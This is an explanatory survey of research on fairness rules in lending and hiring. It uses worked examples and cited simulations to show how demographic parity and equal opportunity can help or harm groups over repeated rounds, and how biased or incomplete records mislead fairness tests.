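The scores and repayment records are real, but the score changes and the bank's profits and losses are assumptions. Nobody received a loan under any of these rules. The repayment rates describe how people handled existing debts, and someone whom a bank would normally refuse might handle a new loan differently. The simulation shows that demographic parity could do harm in a population with these scores, but only studies of real loans can show whether it has.

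### How far the result depends on its assumptions

A flat 150-point penalty looks too severe for people with low scores, who are the ones a fairness rule tends to bring in. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (Mangrum and Wang, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Liberty Street Economics, 2025) measured how far scores fell when a student loan first showed up as 90 days overdue. The average drop was 87 points for people who had been below 620, 143 points for those between 620 and 659, and 165 to 171 points for those with higher scores. The comparison is rough because the study used a different score, from the credit agency Equifax. With an 87-point penalty and a 75-point gain for repaying, the break-even chance of repayment would be 54% instead of 67%. If the gain were only 40 points, it would be 69%.

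Researchers still assume these numbers. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a simulation on the same Federal Reserve data that sorts scores into ten classes. Borrowers move up one class if they repay and down one if they default, so the break-even chance of repayment is 50%.

Liu and colleagues also ignore the effect of rejection on a score because it is so small. A five-point drop would move the break-even chance of repaying only from 67% to 64%. But if being refused set people back by the equivalent of 50 points, for instance because they turned to a much more expensive lender, the break-even chance would fall to 44%. Lending to the 32 people in group B with an even chance of repaying would then do them less harm than refusing them. Liu and colleagues say that their results still hold when rejection does harm, as long as the profit-maximising bank still does not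 lower the group's mean score.

Liu and colleagues assume that the bank loses proportionally more from a default than the borrower does, because a bank can lose the whole sum it lent but earns only the interest. Every loan the bank wants to make therefore also raises the borrower's expected score. But some lenders charge enough interest to earn as much from a repaid loan as they lose on a default. They break even when the chance of repayment is 50%, so they will lend to some people whose expected scores fall as a result. If a fairness rule made such a lender approve more of group B, even the first extra loan would lower the borrower's expected score. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, cite a 2009 study by Skiba and Tobacman as evidence that loans made to maximise profit can hurt borrowers.

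If the bank systematically underestimates B's chances of repaying, it lends to too few people in B, and a fairness rule that raises the lending rate can help over a wider range of rates. In the example, a four-to-one bank that mistook the applicants with an 85% chance of repaying for applicants with a 75% chance would lend to only 10% of B. A rule would then beat no rule if it set B's lending rate between 10% and 55%, instead of between 20% and 44%.

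In the 2003 data, the Federal Reserve found that Black people, on average, fell seriously behind on their accounts more often than others with similar scores, so the data don't suggest that the scores underrated Black borrowers in this way. The Federal Reserve lacked data on wealth and employment that might have explained the difference. It also found that Black borrowers appeared to pay somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans than non-Hispanic white borrowers, which may have made default more likely.

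The model tracks only the mean score, and only over one round of lending. Among ten borrowers who each have a 70% chance of repaying, about seven gain 75 points and three lose 150. The average rises by 7.5 points, but three people end up with much worse credit records. Liu and colleagues stop after one round because the designer of a lending system usually knows when it will be reviewed, and because the wider economy may matter more than the lending rule over longer periods. Models with many rounds can produce different results.

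### When the rule misjudges what borrowers value

Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, consider what a loan is worth to the people who get it, apart from any effect on their credit scores. They find that a fairness rule can harm a disadvantaged group even if no score changes. They also point out that demographic parity amounts to assuming that a loan is worth the same to everybody, while equal opportunity amounts to assuming that it is worth something only to people who repay.

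In their example, scaled here to 300 applicants in each group, 200 people in A have a 75% chance of repaying and 100 have a 25% chance. In B, 100 people are certain to repay and 200 are certain to default. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. That is 200 people in A and 100 in B. If everyone values a loan equally, B is worse off.

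A regulator now imposes equal opportunity, so the bank must lend to the same share of the people who would repay in each group. In A, 150 of the 175 people who would repay have loans, or 86%. In B, all 100 do, so A is the disadvantaged group by this measure. Lending to the remaining 100 people in A would cost the bank 125, while turning away 14 good applicants in B would cost it only 14, so the bank cuts B's loans from 100 to 86.

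Liu and colleagues found that equal opportunity can reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the members who would repay are concentrated among its highest scorers. Demographic parity cannot reduce lending to a group that the bank already approves at a lower rate.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that if the regulator's measure correctly identifies the worse-off group, the rule cannot harm that group, and every member who would have had a loan without the rule still gets one. They assume that loans are worth having on average, which Liu and colleagues doubt for people with a low chance of repaying. So a regulator who identifies the right group can be sure that it will get at least as many loans as it would have had without the rule, but not that its credit scores will rise.

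### Maximising the group's gain directly

Liu and colleagues propose that a bank that wants to help a disadvantaged group should decide how much profit it is willing to give up, then choose the selection rate that raises the group's mean score most within that budget. This is the rate at the top of the outcome curve or, if the bank can't afford that, the highest rate it can afford.

In the example, the four-to-one bank makes a total profit of 10 on its loans to B, counting the profit on one repaid loan as 1. Lending to the 20 people with a 70% chance of repaying would cost it all of that profit and raise B's mean score by 12 points, the most possible. With a budget of 5, it could lend to 10 of those people, and B's mean would rise by 11.25 points. The bank never lends to people whose scores it would expect a loan to lower. The calculation does not use A's selection rate, so the method does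 not guarantee equal treatment by any of the usual definitions.

Rolf and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the 2018 paper, developed the idea into a general method for trading profit against welfare. They show that a bank under demographic parity acts as if it placed a positive value on every loan to the disadvantaged group and a negative value on every loan to the other group. The rule can go wrong because the positive value applies even to loans that are likely to end in default.

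The alternative depends on good predictions of who will benefit. Rolf and colleagues tested their method on data about abalone, a shellfish, with sustainable harvesting as the measure of welfare. The method worked well with limited data, but when they trained the prediction model on only 16 examples, giving any weight to predicted welfare reduced actual welfare. A bank that predicts poorly how loans affect its customers could also leave them worse off.

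### Judging each policy by the population it creates

Lending rules of this kind are an example of performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the people it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that Liu and colleagues' model fits this description. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) used the same framework to ask whether a lender that gives too little weight to fairness can end up worse off itself.

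In the model, the lender chooses how much weight to give fairness, from 0 (it considers only its own losses) to 1 (it considers only fairness). Each weight produces a cut-off for each group. Scores then change depending on whether people repay, default or are turned away, and the same people apply again under the same cut-offs. One policy is better than another if, after its lending has changed people's scores, it does at least as well on both the lender's losses and fairness, and better on at least one.

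A fairer policy can earn a lender more over time because loans just below its break-even point lose almost nothing on average and may produce good customers. If a lender loses 5 on a default and earns 1 on a repaid loan, it breaks even on an applicant with an 83% chance of repaying. If that applicant repays and the higher score means a 90% chance of repaying next time, the expected profit on the next loan is 0.4. If the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. The first loan therefore adds about 0.33 (83% of 0.4) to expected profit in the next round.

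Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this argument holds whenever disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point would, on average, cost the lender less afterwards if approved than if refused. In that case, every fairness weight below a certain level does worse than some higher weight. The proof is simplest when fairness means reducing the burden on the worse-off group, an idea taken from the philosopher John Rawls, because no group's approval rate then falls. If fairness means equalising the groups, the lender may also turn away good applicants from the advantaged group. The result then requires that the lender gain more on one group than it loses on the other, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the advantaged one.

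The test used Federal Reserve data and 500,000 simulated applicants, 12% of them Black. A default lowered an applicant's credit score by 150 points, and a rejection lowered it by 50. Under the Rawlsian goal, when repayment added 37.5 points, fairness weights below about 0.09 did worse than a fairer policy. That threshold rose to 0.19 when repayment added 75 points and to 0.27 when it added 150. At those three weights, the cut-off for Black applicants dropped from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550 respectively, while the cut-off for white applicants did not change. Under the equalising goal, the lender raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to as high as 700, and it lost least when it ignored fairness.

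These findings don't contradict Liu and colleagues. A small weight on fairness extends loans to borrowers just below the lender's break-even point, where a loan can still raise the expected score, while demographic parity can push lending far below that point. But the new result has limits. The simulation measures fairness by rejection rates, so a loan counts as good for the borrower even if default is likely. The comparison also omits any losses on the first round of extra loans. The lender that ignores fairness starts with a higher cut-off for Black applicants than for white ones, which would expose a real bank to a claim of disparate treatment.

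Valdrighi and colleagues also warn about lenders that judge themselves by accuracy, because a lender's accuracy can rise when an applicant becomes worse off. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying. Refusing someone who would have repaid counts as an error, so a refusal is wrong half the time. If the lender approves the loan and the applicant defaults, the chance of repaying may drop to 20%, and refusing the next application is then wrong only a fifth of the time.

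To see whether this could make a harmful policy look good, the researchers ran a simulation in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the weight on fairness grew, Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell, but the lender's accuracy improved, and policies that put little weight on fairness did worse than fairer ones. When the researchers instead counted only the lender's gains and losses on the loans it made, putting weight on fairness never left the lender better off than ignoring it.

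## What happens when decisions repeat and models are retrained

Lenders and employers make decisions in repeated rounds, and each round changes who will be qualified in the next. Many also retrain their software on the results. Over many rounds, a rule that helps a group at first can leave it worse off than it would have been without the rule. A gap between two groups can also persist under rules that treat them alike.

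### A gain that reverses

Mouzannar and colleagues' formula for a group's next qualification rate, π × f₁ + (1 − π) × f₀, depends on what share of qualified people stay qualified (f₁) and what share of unqualified people become so (f₀). Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, split each share according to how people respond to being accepted or rejected:

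f₁ = a₁ × (chance of staying qualified if accepted) + (1 − a₁) × (chance of staying qualified if rejected)

f₀ = a₀ × (chance of becoming qualified if accepted) + (1 − a₀) × (chance of becoming qualified if rejected)

Here a₁ is the share of qualified people whom the institution accepts, and a₀ is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts.

Suppose an employer uses a test that half of qualified applicants pass and all unqualified applicants fail. Of the qualified people it rejects, 95% keep up their skills, but only 75% of those it hires do, because having the job makes them feel secure. Among unqualified people, 30% of those hired become qualified by learning on the job, compared with 20% of those rejected. These rates are the same in groups A and B. If the employer holds everyone to one standard, the share of qualified people who stay qualified (f₁) is 0.85, and the share of unqualified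 people who become qualified (f₀) is 0.2. Any group then eventually settles at a qualification rate of 57.1%. Group A is already at that rate, while group B starts at 20%.

Now the employer gives B applicants extra points, so that all of B's qualified applicants and half of its unqualified ones pass. For B, f₁ falls to 0.75 and f₀ rises to 0.25.

| Round | B's qualification rate without extra points | B's qualification rate with extra points |
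|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 33.0% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 46.9% | 46.3% |
| 4 | 50.5% | 48.1% |
| 5 | 52.8% | 49.1% |
| Long run | 57.1% | 50.0% |

The extra points help at first because most of B is unqualified and gains from training on the job. As more of B becomes qualified, the loss of motivation among skilled workers matters more. From the third round on, B is less qualified than it would have been without the extra points, and it ends up 7 points behind A, although the gap would otherwise have closed. Anyone who evaluated the policy after two rounds would have called it a success. If the employer later drops the extra points, B catches up. If hired workers kept up their skills as well as rejected ones do, B would always be better off with the extra points.

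### When the same rule narrows or widens the gap

Zhang and colleagues study an institution that sees a person's score but not whether they are qualified. In each round, it sets the most profitable cut-offs that satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity. Acceptance may give people a "leg-up", so that they do better afterwards than if they had been rejected, or it may reduce their motivation and make them do worse. The example above combines the two effects, and in such cases small changes in the numbers can reverse the result.

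Suppose that scores reflect qualification equally well in both groups, but the groups respond differently to decisions, for instance because one can afford tutors after a rejection. Both rules lower the cut-off for the disadvantaged group and raise it for the other, so more people in the disadvantaged group are accepted and fewer in the other. This narrows the gap in qualification rates if acceptance helps people become or stay qualified, and widens it if acceptance reduces their motivation.

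The result changes if both groups respond to decisions in the same way but unqualified members of B score lower than unqualified members of A. If acceptance helps people become or stay qualified, and accepting a qualified applicant is profitable enough, equal opportunity always narrows the gap in qualifications. Demographic parity may also narrow it, or may leave A less qualified than B. If the groups would have become equally qualified without either rule, imposing one makes them unequal whenever their scores are distributed differently.

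Zhang and colleagues started with the credit scores and repayment rates of Black and white Americans and assumed various "leg-up" responses, in which getting a loan makes people more likely to repay in the future. Demographic parity generally brought the groups' repayment rates close together, while equal opportunity worsened inequality in some settings.

They propose several remedies. An institution that must satisfy the rule in every round can choose cut-offs that satisfy it but don't maximize profit. These cut-offs are more lenient where acceptance helps people and stricter where it discourages them. Both groups then become more qualified. The institution gives up some profit now, though not necessarily in the long run.

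If the institution doesn't have to satisfy the rule in every round, it can use separate cut-offs to steer the groups towards the same qualification rate, provided both can reach that rate. Suppose A's long-run rate would be 25% if the institution rejected everyone and 75% if it accepted everyone, while B's would reach only 20% even if everyone were accepted. No choice of cut-offs could then equalise the two rates. The only option left would be to change how people respond, by supporting those accepted, those rejected or both. Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending in which training and leadership improved repayment.

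### Identical groups that stay apart

Gaps between groups can also persist when the groups respond to decisions in exactly the same way. *Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu, 2021) models groups that differ only in size and in the share of people who are qualified at the start. A bank applies one cut-off to everyone and retrains its model each round on the whole population. People decide whether to become qualified by copying whoever seems to be doing well, but they see only members of their own group.

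Each round, the odds that a member of a group is qualified (the qualified share divided by the unqualified share) change by a factor of

average success of qualified people / average success of unqualified people

Because everyone faces the same cut-off, the odds of being qualified change by the same factor in every group, so the ratio between the groups' odds stays constant. If two groups of equal size have qualification rates of 60% and 20%, their odds are 1.5 and 0.25, a ratio of six to one. Suppose the population settles at an average rate of 50%, where qualified and unqualified people do equally well and nobody has a reason to switch. By then, both groups' odds have grown by a factor of about 1.63, which puts the rates at 71% and 29%. The gap widens from 40 to 42 percentage points and remains at that level.

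The bank satisfies equalised odds throughout, because scores have the same spread in both groups among qualified people, and also among unqualified people. Lowering the cut-off a little for everyone may shrink the gap, but the old gap returns when the bank raises the cut-off again. Demographic parity did worse in Raab and Liu's simulation, leading to a patronizing equilibrium.

In their own remedy, the bank instead raises the cut-off slightly for the less qualified group and lowers it slightly for the more qualified one, because at the stable outcome a higher cut-off would make becoming qualified more worthwhile. The bank reduces both adjustments as the gap between the groups shrinks. If it also lowers the cut-off for everyone, it need not reject anyone who would have met the common cut-off.

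Separate profit-maximising cut-offs also closed the gap in the simulation, because the bank is stricter with the less qualified group. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, separate standards hold group B back. The results differ because Raab and Liu simulated a case with only one stable qualification rate, so both groups had to reach it.

Raab and Liu acknowledge that their weakest assumption is that people never learn from members of the other group. They expect that even fairly weak contact between the groups would eventually close the gap.

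### Lending over many steps

Liu and colleagues looked at credit scores after one round of loans. In *ML-fairness-gym*, Srinivasan (2020) describes simulations, from a paper written with D'Amour and others, that run the same process for many steps. Two groups start with different distributions of credit scores, and borrowers may apply again once their scores have changed. One bank maximises short-term profit, while another does the same under an equal opportunity constraint, and both learn from the loans they have made.

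The equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group. The group's scores then fell further, and the gap in credit scores became wider than under the profit-maximising bank. But the group also received significantly more loans, so Srinivasan leaves open which bank served the group better.

The simulations also showed that opportunity can be equal in every period but still unequal overall. Suppose a bank approves 90% of qualified applicants in both groups in a good year and 50% in a bad year. If 100 qualified people from group A and 20 from group B apply in the good year, and the numbers are reversed in the bad year, the bank approves 100 of A's 120 qualified applicants (83%) but only 68 of B's 120 (57%).

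### People who leave or stop applying

A group that an institution serves badly may shrink. If non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, the company collects less of their speech and its next version understands them even less well. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, describe this with a short formula:

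next size = current size × share who stay + newcomers

A group that gains 100 newcomers a round and keeps 90% of its members levels off at 1,000 people, and one that gains as many but keeps 80% levels off at 500. Once the sizes differ, an institution that minimises its total errors gives more weight to the larger group. If retention then changes to 92% and 75%, the groups level off at 1,250 and 400.

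A fairness rule can create a loop in which a group that starts to shrink as a share of users keeps shrinking. An institution that can set a separate cut-off for each group would minimise the errors in each, whatever its size. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and a single cut-off for everyone all tie the two groups' cut-offs together, so the institution picks the pair that suits the larger group. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under any of these rules, a group whose share starts to fall keeps losing share if errors drive people away and newcomers arrive at a steady rate. In their simulations, one group could come to dominate even when the other had more newcomers.

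Zhang and colleagues propose equalising whatever makes people leave. If people leave because of errors, the institution should equalise error rates, and the groups then keep the proportions in which newcomers arrive. By the same reasoning, demographic parity would suit a lender whose applicants leave because of refusals. The institution has to know why people leave, and Zhang and colleagues concede that it often won't.

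A similar problem arises when people stop applying. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates lending with 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting characteristics come from a public income dataset. Borrowers become wealthier when they repay loans, and a group applies more often when it is wealthier or has recently had more approvals. The researchers trained a lender to maximise profit minus a penalty for unfairness, which adjusted according to how far the lender was from its fairness target.

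When the target was equal opportunity, the lender met it early. The penalty then faded, and the lender went on much as if it had no fairness target. Men, who started out wealthier, filed four times as many applications and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at about 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. When the target was equal average wealth instead, the gap nearly closed:

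| Lender's goal | Final wealth gap | Lender's profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.50 |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 1,087 | 7.44 |
| Profit and equal wealth | 47 | 4.91 |

The fairness rule in the middle row failed to close the wealth gap but did not widen it compared with the lender that pursued only profit, although Palit and colleagues present the result as long-term harm. The simulator also favours generous lending, because borrowers lose nothing when they default.

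Other researchers have looked for lending policies that become fair over time, instead of imposing a fixed rule in every round. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, choose a fair long-run state and then look for a policy that leads to it. A lender learning such a policy never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. In a simulation reported in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, methods that ignored this problem were no fairer across the whole population than a standard learning algorithm without a fairness goal. A method that accounted for the missing outcomes was as fair as one given those outcomes.

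### Competing lenders

Most of these models have a single lender, but borrowers can usually try several. Even if every lender satisfies equal opportunity, the market as a whole may not. Suppose two banks each approve 80% of qualified applicants in both groups. In group A, the banks' mistakes are unrelated, so only 4% of qualified applicants (20% of 20%) can't get a loan from either bank. In group B, both banks rely on the same sparse credit files and refuse the same people, so that share is 20%.

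Making one bank fairer can even widen the gap across the market. If the second bank had at first approved only 50% of A's qualified applicants, 90% of them could have borrowed from at least one bank, compared with 80% of B's. When the second bank raises its approval rate for A to 80% to satisfy equal opportunity, A's figure rises to 96%, and the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 16.

Competition between lenders can also help. In the loan simulations in *Systemic Fairness* (2023), having several lenders raised the share of qualified applicants who got a loan and reduced the difference between groups. The difference also shrank from round to round, as repayments and defaults moved good and bad borrowers' scores further apart and made good borrowers easier to recognise.

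### Models trained on their predecessors' output

If a bank fills in the missing outcomes of refused applicants with its own model's predictions and trains the next model on them, the new model learns the old model's errors as if they were real outcomes. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tested this kind of retraining on images. They trained a series of classifiers, each on artificial images labelled by the previous one. In two of the tests, the images were digits coloured to form two groups.

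Over 40 generations, accuracy on the digits fell by 10–15%, and the groups increasingly differed in their error rates and in how often they received the favourable label. Ordinary checks could miss this, because each classifier appeared almost perfectly accurate, with no gap in error rates, when the researchers scored it against its predecessor's labels.

Their remedy was to make each batch of training images more representative. They drew more images than they needed, usually 25% more, and tried to fill the batch with equal numbers from every combination of group and label. If a combination ran short, they filled the remaining places at random. This reduced unfairness in both digit tests and in one of the two face tests. It failed in the other because the image generator produced too few usable faces of people who weren't white.

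Accuracy also held up much better when half the training data was real, and rebalancing the batches then made less of a difference. In one of the digit tests, rebalancing widened the gap in error rates after the 15th generation while it continued to narrow the gap in favourable labels.

### Gaps that arise by chance

In the models so far, the groups differ at the outset. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) starts with two identical groups and a selection rule that satisfies equalised odds. A college has places for a fixed share of the population and admits qualified people first. In the paper's main example, 90% of those admitted are qualified in the next generation. Qualified people who are not admitted have a 40% chance of staying qualified, and unqualified people who are not admitted stay unqualified.

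Luck alone makes the groups diverge for a while, especially if they are small. In a simulation of 100 generations with places for 10% of people, the gap between groups of 10 typically came close to its maximum at some point, with nearly all the qualified people in one group. With groups of 100, the largest gap was still about half the maximum.

These gaps fade, but slowly when college matters a great deal. If colleges have places for 30% of people, the equations imply that a small gap halves in about five generations when 90% of those admitted succeed, and in about 48 generations when 99% do.

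The gap becomes permanent if people who miss out on college gain even a small advantage from belonging to the group that is ahead, for instance through contacts who help them find work. If college has places for 30% of people, 90% of those who attend succeed, and nobody stays qualified without college or such help, an advantage of 15 percentage points is enough to leave 60% of the leading group qualified and nobody in the other. A smaller advantage produces a smaller but still permanent gap. In this model the selection rule fails to prevent the gap but doesn't cause it, and a programme that made the groups equal once and then stopped would not keep them equal.

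### How far the models rest on real data

Wyllie and colleagues observed the decline they describe by retraining classifiers, but they worked with images. In the hiring and lending models in this section, the researchers chose how people would respond to being accepted or refused, rather than fitting those responses to records. Some of these models do start from real scores or incomes. Zhang and colleagues say that they simulated the responses because datasets that follow people over time were lacking, and that the probabilities in their formula can be extremely hard to measure. *FairSense* (2025) presents a tool that simulates many combinations of settings to find which matter most for long-term fairness. It takes those settings from earlier studies and describes the result as a "what-if" analysis.

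Ordinary credit data can't fill this gap. Palit and colleagues point out that such data describe people at one moment under one lending rule, so they don't show how the same people would have behaved under another rule. Researchers would need to follow applicants over time while lenders' rules varied.

Simulations can therefore show that lock-in is possible, but not how often it happens. They can also identify what it depends on, such as whether being accepted builds people's skills or reduces their motivation, and whether people leave after being refused.

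## Fairness tests applied to biased or incomplete records

Most fairness tests compare a model's decisions with records of who succeeded in the past. If managers judged one group unfairly, their judgements are in the records, and a model can pass the test by repeating them.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified applicants in each group. Past managers recorded all 50 qualified people in A as successes, but in B they recorded 25 as successes and the other 25 as failures. An employer then trains a model that copies these records exactly, so it selects 50 people from A and 25 from B.

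| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded successes selected | 50 of 50 | 25 of 25 |
| Recorded failures selected | 0 of 50 | 0 of 75 |
| Truly qualified people selected | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

An auditor who has only the records will find that the model satisfies equalised odds perfectly, even though it rejects half of B's qualified applicants. Computer scientists call this label bias, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.

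### Metrics that preserve bias

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a model that reproduced its records without error would always satisfy it, and "bias transforming" otherwise. Equalised odds and equal opportunity are bias preserving, as is calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same chance of success in every group. Demographic parity is bias transforming, and the model that copies its records fails it by selecting 50% of group A and 25% of group B.

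They argue that applying equalised odds without asking how the records arose locks in historical bias. Even a record that looks objective, such as who passed probation, may reflect a hostile workplace, and it covers only people a manager chose to hire. They also cite the algorithm that set A-level grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It reproduced past patterns well because it fitted grades to each school's past results, but strong pupils at schools with weak results got lower marks than they deserved. This disproportionately affected ethnic minorities.

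EU law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States. Wachter and colleagues distinguish between formal equality, which means treating like cases alike, and substantive equality, which also accounts for people's unequal starting positions. They argue that EU law aims at substantive equality and that bias-preserving metrics serve only formal equality.

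If an organisation uses a bias-preserving metric to make decisions where there is a known and unjustified inequality, a court may presume indirect discrimination. The organisation then has to show that it had a legitimate aim and used proportionate means. Wachter and colleagues don't conclude that these metrics are illegal, but they recommend preparing that justification in advance or choosing a bias-transforming metric. They acknowledge that EU law has not yet settled what organisations must actively do to promote substantive equality.

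Correcting a model in favour of a disadvantaged group also carries a legal risk. Some lawyers describe such corrections as positive action, the EU term for measures that favour such groups, which the EU's Court of Justice has treated strictly. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) examines when these corrections count as positive action.

Demographic parity has its own weakness because it ignores real differences in qualification. Suppose the managers were right and only 25 people in B are qualified. The records would look the same, but selecting 50 people from each group would mean hiring 25 unqualified people from B. An employer or bank can't tell from the records alone which situation it is in.

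Wachter and colleagues accept that a bank may have a legitimate interest in lending only to people who can repay, and that this can also protect applicants. They favour conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates between groups among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary or length of employment. Equalised odds requires the same among people with the same recorded outcome. An employer who adopts it has therefore accepted, perhaps without noticing, that the recorded outcome is a fair reason for treating groups differently. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds similar unstated value judgements in the reasoning of the Court of Justice. Wachter and colleagues consider a bias-preserving metric sufficient where the outcome is beyond dispute, such as the result of a biopsy.

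### When the records leave people out

An employer's records can mislead even if every entry is correct, because they show how people performed only if they were hired. This is known as the selective labels problem. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that a model adjusted to be fair on such records can remain unfair to the whole pool of applicants.

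Suppose now that managers recorded results correctly but hired all 50 of A's qualified applicants and only 25 of B's. They went by a test score, and chose at random among people in the same score band. B's qualified applicants score as well as A's, but B had to meet a higher bar:

| Qualified applicants | High score | Middle score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all applicants | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
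| A: hired, so in the records | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| B: all applicants | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| B: hired, so in the records | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

The employer wants its model to satisfy equal opportunity by selecting 80% of the qualified people in each group. In A's records, it reaches 80% by selecting everyone with a high or middle score, which includes 40 of the 50 qualified people. The same cut-off would select all 25 qualified people in B's records, which looks unfair to A. The employer therefore raises B's cut-off and selects only high scorers, which includes 20 of the 25.

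In the records, the model now selects 80% of qualified people in both groups. Among all applicants, it selects 80% of A's qualified people but only 40% of B's. A single cut-off would have selected 80% of both, so the fairness rule created the gap.

Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt", meaning that managers hired qualified people from group A at scores where they rejected qualified people from group B. In practice, employers and banks usually prefer high scorers from every group, so the recorded scores are too high for both. If this distortion is larger for group B, the model can still disadvantage that group, at least over a range of cut-offs.

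To illustrate this, they simulated 100,000 loan applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group. They adjusted a model so that it approved the same share of creditworthy people from each group in the records. For every share they chose between 58% and 95%, the model approved a smaller share of creditworthy applicants from the disadvantaged group than from the other group in the full population. They describe the adjustment as insufficient compensation, so in this simulation the rule failed to close an existing gap.

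Their real data come from stop, question and frisk, a New York programme in which police stopped pedestrians and searched some of them. They trained a model to predict who was illegally carrying a weapon, then adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it would wrongly target the same share of innocent people in every racial group. That share was 11% under equal opportunity and 14% under equalised odds. They gave more weight to records from precincts and racial groups with less frequent stops to estimate the effect on the whole city.

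| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted citywide, equal opportunity | Innocent people wrongly targeted citywide, equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 15% |
| Black | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 20% | 22% |
| Other | 16% | 17% |

The citywide figures are estimates, because nobody knows which of the people police never stopped were carrying weapons. The weighting assumes that, within a precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resembled everyone else in other relevant ways. This assumption is doubtful because officers were supposed to stop people who looked suspicious.

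An employer that has kept its rejected applications can use the same weighting as a remedy. In the example, five middle scorers from B stand for 20, so each would count four times, and B's records would represent 40 qualified people. Selecting 80% of them means taking the 20 high scorers and 12 of the middle scorers. The model would then select 64% of B's qualified applicants instead of 40%. The rate would still be below 80% because managers hired no low scorers from B, which leaves none to weight.

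### When equal opportunity corrects the records

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that an equal opportunity constraint can lead to the most accurate possible model even if the employer trains and tests it on biased records. They assume that the most accurate model selects the same share of each group and makes mistakes equally often in both. They also assume that one group's records are accurate. In the other group's records, managers may have marked successes as failures or left people out, but only at random, regardless of any information the model uses.

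Finally, A must be large enough, and outcomes predictable enough, for A's records to outweigh the errors in B's. If B makes up no more than a third of the applicants and the best model is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people, the result holds for any degree of bias that doesn't erase all of B's successes. The proof also assumes unlimited data.

In the original example, the groups are equally qualified and large enough, so the result depends on whether the managers' errors were random. Suppose all 50 qualified people in B hold a certificate that the others lack, and managers wrongly failed some of them at random. The model can't tell which certificate holders were wrongly failed. If managers recorded only 20 of the 50 as successes, selecting all 50 would count as 30 mistakes and rejecting them all would count as 20, so a model trained only for accuracy would select nobody from B.

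Equal opportunity prevents this because a model that rejects all of B's recorded successes must also reject all of A's, which would count as 70 mistakes in the records. Selecting everyone qualified in both groups would count as only 30, so the employer ends up with the right model. The same reasoning works if managers recorded 25 successes.

Now suppose that managers failed the 25 people in B who had worked part-time, and that CVs show part-time work. The model can then copy the records exactly. Judged against those records it makes no mistakes, so it already satisfies equal opportunity and the constraint changes nothing. The constraint helps in Blum and Stangl's setting because the model there can't copy its records perfectly, whereas Wachter and colleagues' definition concerns a model that can.

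Other fairness rules are less reliable. Equalised odds rules out the best model in the original example, because that model selects 25 of B's 75 recorded failures and none of A's. Demographic parity can also rule it out if managers deleted the 25 records instead of marking them as failures, because the model would then select a third of the 75 people left in B's records, compared with half of A. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints and kinds of data, provided that the most accurate model is fair and robust.

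An employer that knows what errors managers made can also reweight the records. In the original example, counting each of B's recorded successes three times would make successes as common in B's records as in A's. The model would then select all 50 certificate holders. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting can fail when managers both mislabelled people and left others out.

### When biased selection favours the group it harmed

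A model trained on biased hiring records can also favour the group that managers discriminated against. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this "bias reversal". Suppose all applicants have identical CVs, but managers also see interview results that aren't in the data. In both groups, half the applicants interview well and have a 90% chance of succeeding in the job, while the rest have a 50% chance. If managers hire everyone from group A but only the good interviewees from group B, 70% of A's hires and 90% of B's will succeed on average, so a model trained on those hires will favour applicants from B even though the two groups are equally able.

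The records then show that 70% of A's hires succeeded and 90% of B's did. A model trained on those results will rate applicants from B higher, although the groups are identical.

This happens only if the records cover just the people hired, managers held B to a higher standard, they used information that the data lack, and the recorded outcomes are accurate. In the original example, the outcomes are inaccurate because managers recorded 25 of B's qualified people as failures. In the example with test scores, managers used only the score and no information missing from the data, so B's hires were no better than A's hires with the same score.

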